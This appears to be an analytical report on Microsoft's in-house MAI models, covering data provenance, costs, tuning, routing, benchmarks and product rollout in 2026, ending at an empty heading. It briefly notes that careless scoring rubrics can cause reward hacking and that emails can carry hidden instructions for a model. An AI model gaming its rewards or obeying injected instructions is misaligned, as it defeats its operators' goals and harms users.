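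Some text from other companies' models almost certainly entered the training data by accident. Microsoft AI tried to detect and remove AI-written web pages, but such detection is imperfect, and public code from as late as June 2025 must include some that programmers wrote with AI assistants. Every developer that trains on recent public data has this problem, which is different from deliberately collecting a chosen model's answers to train on.

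Microsoft also used OpenAI's tokenizer, o200k_base, which is essentially a list of 200,019 pieces of text with rules for splitting a document into them. It reflects which strings were common in the text OpenAI used to build it, but it contains none of the knowledge in OpenAI's language models. OpenAI has published it, so Microsoft can keep using it without access to OpenAI's services. Microsoft chose it over its own tokenizers for convenience. Changing the tokenizer of a finished model is difficult, but Microsoft could use its own in the next one.

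Alibaba's Qwen models had more influence on what MAI-Base-1 learned. Microsoft AI used a small one, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, to find documents with nearly the same content. The model turns each document into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and software can then compare two lists, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

For example, the two-number lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. Real embeddings are much longer; those for GitHub code have 1,024 numbers. When a group of documents was too similar, Microsoft AI kept only a few of them.

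Removing duplicates this way passes on very little of Qwen's knowledge. But Microsoft AI also computed embeddings for all its web pages and trained its own quality filters on those embeddings. The filters discarded the bottom 70 percent of general English pages. A larger model, Qwen3-30B, graded web pages about code, using instructions that Microsoft AI had refined with about 2,000 human judgments. The pages that passed contained about 233 billion tokens, less than 1 percent of the distinct tokens in the pre-training data.

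Qwen therefore helped select the text used to train MAI-Base-1, and any blind spots it has could affect that selection. It did not generate the text, so this was not distillation in the usual sense. Using Qwen also does not give Alibaba leverage over Microsoft, which can run the downloaded models on its own computers and replace them later. Suleyman's statement that Microsoft built every component itself is still an exaggeration.

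The AI judges used in reinforcement learning could matter more. A judge's scores can shape a model's behavior without giving it answers to copy. Microsoft AI states in the EU summary that its own models graded the data for instruction following, tool use and agentic tasks. It does not name the judges that compared answers to science problems or scored safety and style. If any came from another company, "no distillation" would still be accurate, but that company's model would have influenced which answers MAI-Thinking-1 was trained to give.

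## Microsoft's case for training its own models: cost and control

Microsoft could already use OpenAI's weights, so it could have obtained cheap models more easily by continuing to distill small ones from OpenAI's large ones, as it did for Phi. Instead, it hired researchers and used scarce chips to build MAI-Thinking-1, repeating much of what OpenAI had already done. Its executives defend the expense on grounds of cost and control.

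### The argument in Microsoft's words

Suleyman spoke of "long term self-sufficiency" at the launch. He put it more strongly in a June interview quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft AI CEO*, saying Microsoft had to be "truly self-sufficient in AI" and able to train models "at the absolute frontier", while remaining OpenAI's partner.

During a press visit to Microsoft's Silicon Valley campus, Sophie Lebrecht, whom the company had hired from Ai2 in March, said it was important for Microsoft to be "self-sustaining" and avoid "huge dependencies" in a "very fast-moving, highly fluctuating environment", according to TechCentral.ie's *Microsoft unveils AI models in push for independence from OpenAI* (2026). In such a market, the best supplier may be overtaken or move closer to a competitor within a year.

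Nadella said on the April earnings call that Microsoft was building its own models to "differentiate our high-value copilots and agents" and to reduce the cost of goods sold. At Build he made the hardware case, citing a 30 percent improvement from the company's Maia 200 chip, and Suleyman expanded on it in his part of the keynote.

Microsoft expects its own models to cost less per request. It also says that it can decide what they should be good at and when to release them, fit them to its chips and products, and know what data went into them. On the product page for MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI argues that a developer who cannot account for what shaped a model cannot "credibly improve it". Outside observers add that having its own models gives Microsoft bargaining power, since a supplier has to be more careful with a customer that can make its own.

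### What the 1.4-fold gain means

Maia 200 is Microsoft's own chip for running AI models. Nadella said in April that it produced over 30 percent more tokens per dollar than the latest chips in Microsoft's data centers, which would lower the cost of a token by about 23 percent (1 − 1 ÷ 1.3). On its next earnings call, in late July, Microsoft (2026) said the chip was running OpenAI's models as well as MAI models. Microsoft can therefore get at least some of that saving without training its own models.

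Suleyman's 1.4-fold gain is more specific to MAI models. In the launch post, Suleyman called it an "efficiency boost" from designing the models together with the chip. In the keynote transcript, Microsoft AI gives the unit, which is performance per watt. The energy for each token falls to:

1 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 0.71 of the earlier amount

That saves 29 percent on electricity but less on the whole cost of a request, because Microsoft also has to pay for chips and buildings. If electricity made up 10 percent of the cost, the gain would lower the total by about 3 percent. The gain is worth much more where the power supply limits how many chips a data center can run, because Microsoft could get up to 40 percent more work from the same site.

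Suleyman presented the 1.4-fold gain as coming on top of the 30 percent, but the first is per watt and the second per dollar, so they can't be meaningfully multiplied. The baseline is also unclear. Suleyman had just mentioned testing Maia 200 against Nvidia's GB200, so he may have been comparing the two chips. If so, part of the gain comes from the chip and would also benefit OpenAI's models.

A developer that designs a model and a chip together can size the model's layers to suit the chip's memory and arithmetic units. Licensing a finished OpenAI model does not fully provide this advantage. Microsoft can improve the software that runs the model, but changing the layers would require more training.

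### How Frontier Tuning works

Frontier Tuning, which Microsoft announced at Build, applies reinforcement learning to one organization's work. Microsoft's *Frontier Tuning* (2026) describes the service, and Microsoft (2026) explained a similar loop for Foundry developers two weeks later. The process runs roughly as follows:

1. The company chooses a task and defines what counts as a good result, in a scoring guide called a rubric.
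2. It brings its documents, terminology and workflows into a reinforcement learning environment. The environment contains virtual copies of the company's tools, so an agent can practice without changing any live system.
3. The agent attempts the task repeatedly. Software records each run, called a trace, and a grader scores it against the rubric.
4. The system learns from the scores. It can adjust the model's weights, or leave them alone and improve the instructions and software around the model.
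5. The company keeps the changes that raise the score and puts the improved agent to work. Its new traces become material for the next round.

The method is the same one Microsoft AI used on MAI-Thinking-1, applied to a narrower job. A tax adviser or a food company supplies a scoring guide in place of a mathematics answer key. The results depend on that guide, because a careless one can lead to reward hacking.

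A tuned agent can try several models, from both Microsoft AI and OpenAI, before answering a request. The customer's data and tuned models stay inside the customer's "compliance boundary", the part of Microsoft's cloud where the customer's own security rules apply. Only people with access to the training data can use the resulting model. This protects confidential files, but a company that trains on its most restricted documents may end up with a model that few of its employees can use.

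Microsoft started the service as a private preview in which its engineers helped customers define the task and run the tuning. It opened the preview to more customers on November 18 but had not yet made the service generally available (Microsoft, 2026).

### What the trials measured

Suleyman's main example at Build was a MAI model tuned for Excel, which he said was comparable to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on public and private benchmarks and up to ten times as efficient. According to Microsoft AI's footnote to the transcript, the efficiency figure is a projection of output tokens per dollar, based on OpenAI's public prices and on MAI prices adjusted for model size. Microsoft AI did not present it as a measurement of either model's running costs in Excel.

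The tenfold figure is based on public prices, but Microsoft pays only for computing when it uses OpenAI's models in Excel. OpenAI's public prices also have to help cover its research, so the figure is more useful to an outside customer comparing price lists than as an estimate of Microsoft's own saving. It doesn't account for how many tokens each model needs to finish a task.

In July, Microsoft AI's *Hill-Climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* (2026) described how the company further trained a copy of MAI-Code-1-Flash, the small programming model, in an Excel environment where it learned the program's tools and common spreadsheet work. Based on feedback from users of the live product, the company rated the model "on par with GPT-5.6 for the most common tasks". User feedback is better evidence than a benchmark because it comes from real work, but the most common tasks are probably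 also among the easier ones.

The July article attributes the lower cost to the model running on Nvidia's older H100 and A100 chips, though it does not repeat the tenfold figure. Microsoft already owns many of these chips, and using them leaves newer ones free for other work.

Suleyman said that a MAI model tuned for the consulting firm McKinsey had the highest win rate of the models tested, beating GPT-5.5 on quality at a tenth of the cost. A win rate is the share of comparisons in which judges prefer a model's answer. Microsoft AI did not publish the rate, the number of tasks or who judged the answers. It also did not say whether it had tuned GPT-5.5 for the same tasks. If it had not, the trial shows that a specialized model can beat a general one, but gives no reason to prefer a MAI model to a tuned OpenAI model.

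Land O'Lakes, the American dairy cooperative, tried MAI-Thinking-1 on tasks in its butter formulation process. It tuned a copy of the model on thousands of internal documents, along with employees' Teams messages and Outlook emails, according to Josh Bersin's *The Enormous Potential For Microsoft Frontier Fine Tuning* (2026). Bersin's company is a Frontier Tuning customer.

ZenML, a company that catalogs such projects, describes a different setup. It says Microsoft collected traces from the larger GPT-5.5 and used them to train the supporting software and reward models around a reasoning model with 5 billion parameters. That is the active parameter count of MAI-Code-1-Flash, not MAI-Thinking-1, so Land O'Lakes may have tried more than one model. If ZenML is right, an OpenAI model helped determine which answers the smaller model was rewarded for, and the project was less independent of OpenAI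 than the MAI name implies. Microsoft's announcement lists Land O'Lakes as an early customer but reports no result.

The clearest figure comes from Microsoft's human resources department, where the share of tasks completed successfully rose from 13 to 87 percent. Microsoft does not give the number of tasks or name the model. An improvement that large must depend heavily on the department's own knowledge, which the untuned system lacked, so tuning an OpenAI model on the same material might have helped just as much.

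### A break-even example

Training a model makes financial sense if it saves enough on each request to repay the cost of developing it. The number of requests needed is:

N = F ÷ (c_partner − c_own)

F is the cost of developing the model. The other two terms are the costs of answering one request with a partner's model and with Microsoft's own. If the partner's model costs no more per request than Microsoft's own, the investment never pays for itself.

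Microsoft has not published these costs, so this example assumes that F is $500 million for one generation of models, including experiments, data and salaries, and that a request costs 0.2 cents with Microsoft's model. The final training of MAI-Base-1 would be a small part of F, about $19 million for 4.8 million GPU-hours at an assumed $4 each. To convert requests into time, the example also assumes 20 requests per working day from each of the 30 million paid Microsoft 365 Copilot seats that Microsoft reported in July, or 600 million requests a day.

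| Partner's model | Cost per request | Saving per request | Requests to break even | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented at the public price | 2.0 cents | 1.8 cents | 28 billion | 46 |
| Large model under license, computing only | 0.6 cents | 0.4 cents | 125 billion | 208 |
| Small model under license, computing only | 0.3 cents | 0.1 cents | 500 billion | 833 |

Microsoft would recover its money in about two months if its model replaced a rented one, but in more than three years if it replaced a small licensed one. The table also assumes that Microsoft's model can handle every request. If it could handle only a quarter of them, each period would be four times as long. Recovering the money by replacing the small licensed model would then take about 13 years, well beyond the end of the OpenAI license in 2032.

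Few models stay in use for that long. GitHub scheduled the first version of MAI-Code-1-Flash for retirement 100 days after its launch. A successor can reuse much of the software and data, so Microsoft doesn't pay all of F again. But OpenAI's models are also getting cheaper to run.

Small models look more likely to recover their development costs. If an image or voice model cost $20 million to develop and saved 0.4 cents per request, it would break even after 5 billion requests. Suleyman said that ten people built Microsoft's audio model, so a low development cost is plausible for models of this kind.

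### What Microsoft can save on OpenAI's models

The main objection to the cost argument is that Microsoft can already use OpenAI's models without paying a royalty. Hood, the chief financial officer, told investors in April that the intellectual property from Microsoft's partnerships was "obviously free to us for a long time". Replacing an OpenAI model in Word or Excel therefore saves money only if the replacement needs less computing.

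Demand for Microsoft's cloud still exceeded supply in July, and Hood said that efficiency gains were "quickly monetized", meaning that the company could soon sell the capacity it freed. While the shortage lasts, an hour of chip time saved in Excel is worth what an Azure customer would pay for it. The shortage also raises the cost of training, since Azure cannot rent out the chips that Microsoft AI uses.

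Microsoft has also reported savings in its own products, which are better evidence than the Excel projection because they concern Microsoft's own costs. In July, Nadella said that MAI-Voice-2-Flash had cut GPU costs by 89 percent in Dynamics 365, Microsoft's business software, and that MAI-Image-2.5 had cut them by up to 84 percent in PowerPoint. Microsoft did not identify the models used for comparison, and its own models can take over voice and image generation more easily than general reasoning.

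Large savings are also possible without new models. Nadella said on the same call that Microsoft had quadrupled the throughput of Copilot workloads since January by improving chips, systems and software. If hardware costs stayed the same, that would cut the cost of a request by 75 percent, close to the PowerPoint figure.

Distillation is the alternative that most weakens Microsoft's argument. If a small Excel model is cheap because it is small and specialized, Microsoft could distill one from an OpenAI model, as it did with Phi, and avoid most of F. The savings in Excel and PowerPoint are therefore a good reason to use small models. They are a much weaker reason to pre-train a trillion-parameter model from scratch, and Microsoft needs its arguments about control to justify that.

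### What Microsoft pays Anthropic

The cost argument applies more strongly to Anthropic's models, because Microsoft pays for Claude as a customer. Holmes reported in The Information's *Cowork Versus Copilot* that Microsoft was on track to spend more than $500 million a year on Anthropic's models for Copilot. The Decoder's *Despite OpenAI partnership, Microsoft is one of Anthropic's biggest customers* cites The Information for a figure of "nearly $500 million".

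The estimate seems to come from a single month. According to AI CERTs, a training company, The Information published the story in January 2026, and its sources put the payment for July 2025 at over $40 million. Over twelve months, that comes to at least $480 million, which explains both versions. Microsoft added Claude to Microsoft 365 Copilot after July 2025, so the actual bill in 2026 was probably higher.

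At first, some of this money also went through a competitor. According to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Will Use Anthropic Models in Office 365 Copilot*, Microsoft planned to buy access to Anthropic's models through Amazon Web Services, which hosted them. Microsoft's product leaders thought Claude Sonnet 4 was better than OpenAI's models in small but important ways, such as making more polished slides.

$500 million is a modest sum for a company of Microsoft's size. Microsoft expected its cost of goods sold to be nearly $30 billion in the July to September quarter, and a quarter's payments to Anthropic at the 2025 rate would be less than half a percent of that. In the previous quarter, it recorded a $3.2 billion gain on its investment in Anthropic, equal to more than six years of payments at that rate. Even if MAI models replaced Claude everywhere at a tenth of the cost, Microsoft would save about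 $450 million a year, slightly less than the assumed cost of one generation of models.

Microsoft could save more as use grows, and Anthropic's best models are expensive. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) claims that MAI Code 2, released in November, has 98 percent of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40 percent of the price, and 96 percent of the quality of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at 5 percent of the price. By these figures, Opus costs eight times as much as Sol. Microsoft could save nearly the whole price of a coding request by moving it from Opus to its own model, while moving one from Sol saves only some computing.

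Bloomberg reported in July that Microsoft was increasingly worried about the cost of OpenAI's and Anthropic's top models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft is reportedly ditching OpenAI’s and Anthropic’s AI models* (2026). The worry about OpenAI's models fits Hood's account, since a model that is free to license can still be expensive to run.

### What control is worth

The clearest example of Microsoft's control over its MAI models is its ability to choose what to train, which it did not have under the OpenAI license. It could choose to build a small programming model able to use Copilot's tools, then turn that into an Excel model within weeks.

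Knowing the training data also helps Microsoft diagnose problems, even though the company overstated how much of it was licensed. When the STEM-heavy mixture fell behind in a large model, Microsoft's researchers could trace the likely cause to two repetitive sources. They could not do this with an OpenAI model without access to OpenAI's data.

In July, Nadella argued that controlling the software around the models protects Microsoft against losing any one of them. If memory, tools and company data are separate from the model, he said, "every model is substitutable". He said customers should not be "left high and dry" if a model disappears. He pointed to Microsoft's security software, in which the small MAI-Cyber-1-Flash handles 90 percent of the tasks and a frontier model handles the rest.

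A company can get much of this protection by buying from several suppliers, but an in-house model adds a fallback that no supplier can withdraw or reprice. Even so, the security example still needs an outside model for the hardest tenth of the work. The plan is also in some tension with the way Microsoft trains its models. MAI-Code-1-Flash does well in Copilot partly because Microsoft trained it in Copilot's harness, and the better a model fits one set of tools, the more a customer may lose when another model replaces it.

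That fallback also helps in negotiations, even if Microsoft never fully uses it. The Decoder suggested that Microsoft bought from Anthropic partly to strengthen its position with OpenAI, and a good MAI model would strengthen Microsoft's position with both companies. The benefit is hard to measure because it would be a price increase that never happened or better terms when the OpenAI license comes up for renewal.

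To get these benefits, Microsoft duplicates work. OpenAI and Microsoft AI both train large language models, and Microsoft has a right to use the results of both. Microsoft's operating expenses rose 10 percent in the quarter to June 2026, which it attributed to computing capacity, talent and data for research and development, but it did not disclose how much of that went to MAI models. The spending looks wasteful if the OpenAI partnership lasts and OpenAI stays ahead, but more like insurance if the license lapses in 2032, since it takes more than a few months to assemble a team that knows how to pre-train large models.

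The models' value as insurance against dependence on OpenAI depends on how good they are. According to TechCentral.ie, MAI-Thinking-1 came roughly a year and a half after the first reasoning models, and The Decoder judged it about level with DeepSeek V3.2, an older Chinese model. Constellation Research's *Why Microsoft AI's approach is right time, right place* also describes Microsoft as catching up but argues that it has the right approach.

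By the autumn, Microsoft wanted its models to come close to the leading ones three to six months after those appeared, while costing much less to train, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, a summary of the October earnings call. If Microsoft achieves that, losing access to every partner's models would set its products back by months instead of years. That delay would hardly matter for cleaning up a spreadsheet, but it would matter much more in programming and security, where customers may pay for the best model available and can buy it elsewhere.

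### What customers gain and lose

A customer may get a cheaper model tuned to its business. Suleyman contrasted such customers with companies that "rent intelligence from a shared model that learns from everyone", and promised that only the customer would control the tuned model. For a firm whose advantage lies in its methods, such as a consultancy or a law firm, that promise could matter more than a slightly higher benchmark score.

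Microsoft's savings will not automatically reach its customers. Hood said using a wider range of models was an opportunity to improve Microsoft's profit margins. When a subscription has a fixed price per seat, Microsoft keeps what it saves by using a cheaper model, unless it lowers the price or adds features. Customers who pay by use are more likely to benefit, because they can compare the price of each model.

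A company that tunes a MAI model also becomes more dependent on Microsoft. Gartner's *First Take* (2026), written after the April models, expects Microsoft to appeal to businesses that prefer a single vendor, but advises product leaders to use several. Microsoft says "the model is swappable; the learning stays yours". This is true of the documents, the rubric and the recorded traces, which a company could use to tune another model, but not of the adjusted weights, which work only in the model they belong to.

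A sensible test of whether a company owns its AI capability, described by ZenML, is to replace the underlying model and see whether performance holds up on the company's private tests. Few customers can have run this test on Frontier Tuning yet, since the service was still in private preview in late November.

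## July to December 2026: MAI models in Microsoft's products, and what still comes from partners

On July 7, 2026, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had started sending some requests in its own products to MAI models instead of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. According to SiliconANGLE, an unnamed person familiar with Microsoft's AI strategy said that MAI models were handling "tens of thousands of prompts" in programs such as Excel and Outlook. By comparison, Copilot processed many millions of prompts a week.

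If the first figure is also weekly, MAI's share was probably below 1 percent. For example, 50,000 prompts out of 10 million would be 0.5 percent. *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026) described the change as incremental, with OpenAI and Anthropic still handling most of Copilot's traffic.

The figure seems to leave out GitHub Copilot, where MAI-Code-1-Flash had been available since June. It also reflects little of the change in images and speech, where Microsoft was replacing its partners' models faster. Campus Technology's *Microsoft Moving to Internally Developed AI Models in Office Apps* (2026) reports that Suleyman had said MAI transcription models would begin to power Teams.

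### How a product chooses a model

When someone asks Copilot to tidy a spreadsheet, the product adds the relevant cells and a list of tools to the request, and a program called a router usually decides which model gets it. Stan reports that Microsoft uses MAI models where cost or data residency (keeping a customer's data in a particular country or region) favors them.

Microsoft does not appear to have published its routing rules for Excel and Outlook, but routers generally work in two steps. The router first rules out any model that the customer's administrator has not allowed, that would take the data out of the permitted region, or that cannot accept a text of that length. From the rest, it picks the model with the lowest cost for which:

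p ≥ p_min

Here p is the estimated probability that the model will handle the request well, and p_min is the lowest probability the product's developers will accept. The estimate can come from fixed rules or from a small model that reads the request first. Some products instead send every request to a cheap model, then send the ones it fails on to a larger model. Microsoft also sells routing to its cloud customers. Foundry's Model Router, which Microsoft (2025) described in December 2025, can divide an application's requests among Claude, GPT and other models.

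Microsoft's clearest published example is MDASH, the system for finding security flaws in which MAI-Cyber-1-Flash handles up to 90 percent of the tasks. Suleyman (2026), in *Optimizing the frontier performance curve*, identified the model that gets the hardest 10 percent as OpenAI's GPT-5.4. If a task costs 1 unit with the small model and 10 units with the large one (invented numbers), the average cost is:

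0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 units

That is 81 percent less than sending everything to GPT-5.4. But the OpenAI model accounts for 1 of the 1.9 units, or 53 percent of the spending. Microsoft can therefore look much less dependent on a partner when measured by number of prompts than by computing spending.

Suleyman also reported that MDASH came first on CyberGym, a security benchmark, 12 points ahead of Anthropic's Mythos at half the cost. The tested system also used GPT-5.4, so the result does not show that MAI-Cyber-1-Flash alone would beat Mythos.

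### The products using MAI models by late July

In the same article, which he published on July 29, Suleyman wrote that Microsoft had shipped more than a dozen new models since the previous quarter. He listed the products that used them:

| Product | MAI model | Role |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | MAI-Code-1-Flash | One of several models available |
| Excel | A version of MAI-Code-1-Flash with further training | Common spreadsheet tasks |
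| Bing Image Creator | MAI-Image-2.5-Flash | Default model |
| PowerPoint | MAI-Image-2.5-Flash | Images |
| OneDrive | MAI-Image-2.5-Flash | Default for the main kinds of photo editing |
| Dynamics 365 Contact Center | MAI-Voice-2-Flash | Speech for automated call-center agents |
| Dragon Copilot | MAI-Transcribe-1.5 | Multilingual transcription for medical staff |
| MDASH | MAI-Cyber-1-Flash | Up to 90 percent of tasks |

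Microsoft had gone furthest in replacing its partners' models in images and speech. Suleyman said that its own model cut GPU costs in PowerPoint by up to 84 percent compared with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. In OneDrive, people saved 26 percent more of their edits after Microsoft switched models, which suggests that they were not disappointed with the cheaper one.

Dragon Copilot, which helps medical staff with their notes, is a demanding use for a transcription model. Suleyman wrote that 170,000 medical providers use it and that it processed 28 million patient encounters in one quarter. In Microsoft's tests, the MAI model halved the error rate for transcribing speech and identifying the language. Suleyman put the number of languages at 58, but the model card for MAI-Transcribe-1.5 lists 43, so Microsoft had either extended the model or was using something else for the other 15.

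Microsoft AI reported that "millions of developers" had used MAI-Code-1-Flash since June. In Visual Studio Code, they accepted its code about 10 percent more often than code from GPT-5.4 mini or Claude Haiku 4.5. Its users were also 6 percent more likely to return on several days than those of GPT-5.4 mini, and 11 percent more likely than those of Haiku.

These figures come from real work, but they may not be a fair comparison of the models. If Copilot's automatic setting sent MAI-Code-1-Flash the easier requests, developers would accept more of its code for that reason alone. Microsoft AI does not say that it assigned requests at random. It also does not say what share of Copilot's requests the model handled. The "millions of developers" could include many who used the model only once.

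Suleyman's list did not include MAI-Thinking-1, which was contributing only indirectly, as the starting point for MAI-Code-1-Flash and the Excel model. In July, Microsoft AI was using the same approach to train models for Copilot Chat, Outlook and PowerPoint.

### MAI-Thinking-1 in preview

Microsoft made MAI-Thinking-1 more widely available in August by offering it as a preview in Foundry and bringing it to the EU. In the Foundry listing, Microsoft AI claimed "the best price-to-performance ratio in its weight class" but gave no price, so customers could not check the claim there.

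The Foundry listing limits the model's output to 64,000 tokens. Microsoft AI allowed the model two to four times as many in the tests behind the mathematics scores it published in June. If the Foundry limit includes the model's reasoning, as such limits usually do, customers may not be able to reproduce those scores.

Microsoft AI also cautions that it has not evaluated the model for fully autonomous agents that act on untrusted outside content without human oversight or controls in the surrounding software. An assistant that reads incoming email regularly processes such content, since anyone can send a message with hidden instructions for the model. Microsoft could add the controls in a product like Outlook, but the caution may help explain why it began with narrower models.

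### MAI Code 1.1 Flash

On August 11, Microsoft released MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, a successor to its small programming model. The *MAI-Code-1.1-Flash model card* (2026) lists 138 billion parameters, 5 billion of them active, and a context window of 256,000 tokens. The model accepts images as well as text, so a developer can give it a screenshot of a web page to build.

According to the card, Microsoft AI built the small model from a version of the much larger MAI-Thinking-1, taken from the middle of its training and "compressed" to 5 billion active parameters. The card does not describe the compression.

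Microsoft tested four models in GitHub Copilot's harness:

| Model | SWE-Bench Verified | Tokens per task | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | 72.6% | 8,600 | 62.9% | 17,000 |
| MAI-Code-1-Flash | 71.6% | 10,800 | 51.7% | 14,200 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.8% | 20,900 | 49.4% | 25,500 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 69.2% | 9,400 | 60.7% | 21,900 |

The new model improved most on the command-line test, Terminal-Bench, where its score rose by 11 points. Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 1.1 Flash* (2026) gives the relative gain, 22 percent. MAI-Code-1.1-Flash also beat GPT-5.4 mini, OpenAI's small model, by only 3.4 and 2.2 points on the two tests. Small leads like these are not very reliable. In June, Microsoft AI reported a score of 66.6 percent for Haiku 4.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, and in August the same model scored 69.8 percent in Copilot's harness. This 3.2-point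 difference is about as large as the new MAI model's lead over Haiku.

Microsoft AI writes that the model uses 25 percent fewer tokens per task in GitHub Copilot. The model card shows that it uses 20 percent fewer tokens on SWE-Bench Verified but 20 percent more on Terminal-Bench. The model seems to have improved at command-line work partly by using more tokens.

The price cut matters more than either change. Microsoft reduced the price to a quarter of the first version's, which would be about $0.19 per million input tokens and $1.13 per million output tokens. Counting only output, an average task would cost about 1 cent instead of 5 on SWE-Bench Verified, and about 2 cents instead of 6 on Terminal-Bench. Microsoft AI also reported that developers returned 9 percent more often and that "code survival", the share of the model's code that developers keep, rose by 4 percent.

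On October 7, Microsoft AI released a version that people can download and run on their own computers. It used quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer bits. With 3 bits per parameter, the weights take up:

138 × 10⁹ × 3 ÷ 8 ≈ 52 gigabytes

Microsoft AI recommends a computer with more than 120 gigabytes of memory, since the machine must also hold the text the model is working on and run other programs. That still excludes nearly all laptops. Microsoft AI said the smaller version performs comparably to the original on the two tests in the table but did not give the scores.

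Copilot's router can send suitable work to the local model and leave harder tasks to models in the cloud. Microsoft AI planned to offer this as an experiment by the end of October. The developer pays nothing for local requests, and Microsoft doesn't need a data-center chip to answer them, which is useful while it has too few chips to meet demand.

### The models announced at Ignite

On November 17, Microsoft announced seven more MAI models at Ignite, its conference for business customers. They included two programming models, MAI Code 2 and MAI Code 2 Flash; the security model MAI Cyber 2 Flash; and the image generator MAI Image 2.7. Microsoft AI's list of current models also includes MAI-Transcribe-2 and MAI-Realtime-1, which holds spoken conversations. The reasoning model on that list is still MAI-Thinking-1.

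MAI Code 2 is the first MAI programming model that Microsoft recommends for difficult work. GitHub (2026) suggests it for deep debugging, changes across many files and reasoning about a whole codebase, and suggests the Flash version for explanations and routine fixes. Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 2 and Code 2 Flash* (2026) describes both as models for everyday business programming. According to TrustList's software directory entry *MAI Code 2* (2026), Microsoft says it has not yet tuned them for fundamental scientific research or for agents that work on one task for a very long time. Customers who need a model for either purpose would still have to use a partner's.

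TrustList notes that Microsoft applied a 50 percent promotional discount to MAI Code 2 when comparing its cost with those of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. In *微软编程 AI 模型*, published on the Chinese technology site DoNews, 吴 (2026) gives the dollar amounts behind the comparison, which average $0.309 per task for MAI Code 2, $0.761 for GPT-6.1 Sol and $6.306 for Opus 5.5. MAI Code 2 Flash costs $0.052, which by Microsoft's percentages implies about $0.08 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and $0.26 for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5.

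If the discount halves the bill, the regular cost is twice as high:

| Comparison | MAI cost relative to competitor, with discount | Without discount |
|---|---|---|
| MAI Code 2 and GPT-6.1 Sol | 41% | 81% |
| MAI Code 2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 5% | 10% |
| MAI Code 2 Flash and GPT-6 Luna | 65% | 130% |
| MAI Code 2 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 | 20% | 40% |

At the regular price, MAI Code 2 would be only a little cheaper than GPT-6.1 Sol, and the Flash version would cost more than GPT-6 Luna, so the claim that MAI models greatly undercut OpenAI's depends heavily on the promotion. Both MAI models would still be much cheaper than Anthropic's. The table shows what customers pay, and Microsoft's own costs may compare differently.

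MAI Code 2 Flash averaged 61.0 percent on three programming tests, ahead of GPT-6 Luna at 55.1 and Haiku 5.5 at 53.9, so its higher price might be worth paying. For MAI Code 2, Microsoft averaged four tests, which can hide a weak result on one of them. *Microsoft MAI Code 2 Review* (Aleinikov, 2026) points to a "cliff" on SWE-Atlas, one of the four. Microsoft also had 258 people compare web interfaces without knowing which model had made them, and they preferred MAI Code 2's to those of one competing model 64 percent of the time.

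Microsoft AI claims that its MAI Cyber 2 Flash security model beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the CyberGymE2E benchmark at less than 2 percent of the cost per task. If the model does as well on real code, MDASH should need a partner's model for fewer tasks than it did in July.

The Taiwanese business outlet 商傳媒 thought Microsoft was clearly trying to move developers' work from outside models to its own. Its article *微軟 Ignite 發表自研 AI 模型 力推企業基礎建設叫陣同業* (2026) reports that Suleyman described the approach as putting more tokens, knowledge and expertise into a model of the same size. Microsoft AI had already done this with MAI-Base-1.

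Microsoft also made Decision-1.1 generally available at Ignite. The model makes quick choices inside other software, such as how to classify a message or where to route a request. It gives a confidence score with each answer, so the software can pass uncertain cases on. According to *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI* (Dotson, 2026), Microsoft built it on Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model with 26 billion parameters. 商傳媒 reports that more than 4,000 business customers use it. Google cannot easily take Gemma away from Microsoft, but Decision-1.1 still relies on Google's pre-training.

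### Comparison with the leading models

By December 2026, the strongest public models were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in November, and an OpenAI model came second. Aleinikov gives Gemini 4 Neon a score of 61.

This index does not seem to have a score for any MAI language model. When TrustList listed MAI Code 2 in November, it found no independent test or ranking that included the model. The index from May does not help place MAI-Thinking-1 either, because Artificial Analysis has since changed the tests.

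Microsoft's own results allow only a rough comparison. In its tests of everyday programming, MAI Code 2 averaged 98 percent of GPT-6.1 Sol's scores and 96 percent of Opus 5.5's. But OpenAI and Anthropic had newer models by December, and the index also measures skills other than programming. Microsoft's aim of staying three to six months behind the leaders looks plausible for programming, but in general reasoning its latest released model was already some way behind them when it came out in June.

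### What Copilot and Foundry still get from partners

The best evidence about Copilot as a whole is still from July, when OpenAI and Anthropic models handled most of the traffic. TrustList's *MAI Code 2 Flash* (2026) reports that Microsoft has since tuned the small programming model into MAI Work Flash, which serves Microsoft 365 products and Fabric IQ, a service that helps AI agents use a company's data. This appears to result from the plan to extend the Excel method to Outlook, PowerPoint and Copilot Chat. Microsoft does not appear to have disclosed how many requests MAI Work Flash handles.

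MAI's share must have grown since the summer, because Microsoft now has a model for the whole range of office products. It could still be far below half, since going from 0.5 percent to 50 percent would take a hundredfold increase. Microsoft also kept its partners' models in GitHub Copilot, where paying users can choose between them and MAI Code 2.

In Foundry, Microsoft earns money whichever model a customer picks, so it has less reason to push its own. Microsoft said it added Claude in 2025 because developers had asked for it alongside OpenAI's models. In July 2026, it announced a partnership with the French company Mistral to offer models that governments and other customers can run on fully disconnected systems.

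Microsoft does not appear to publish Foundry sales by model, but its own language models were hard to buy there. MAI-Thinking-1 was in preview in August, and MAI Code 2 Flash was in preview with limited access in November. Companies tend to avoid previews for important systems because they often lack the usual service guarantees, so Foundry customers who needed a general language model for such a system were probably still buying OpenAI's or Anthropic's. MAI models could compete properly in images, transcription and speech.

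### OpenAI's share of Microsoft's business

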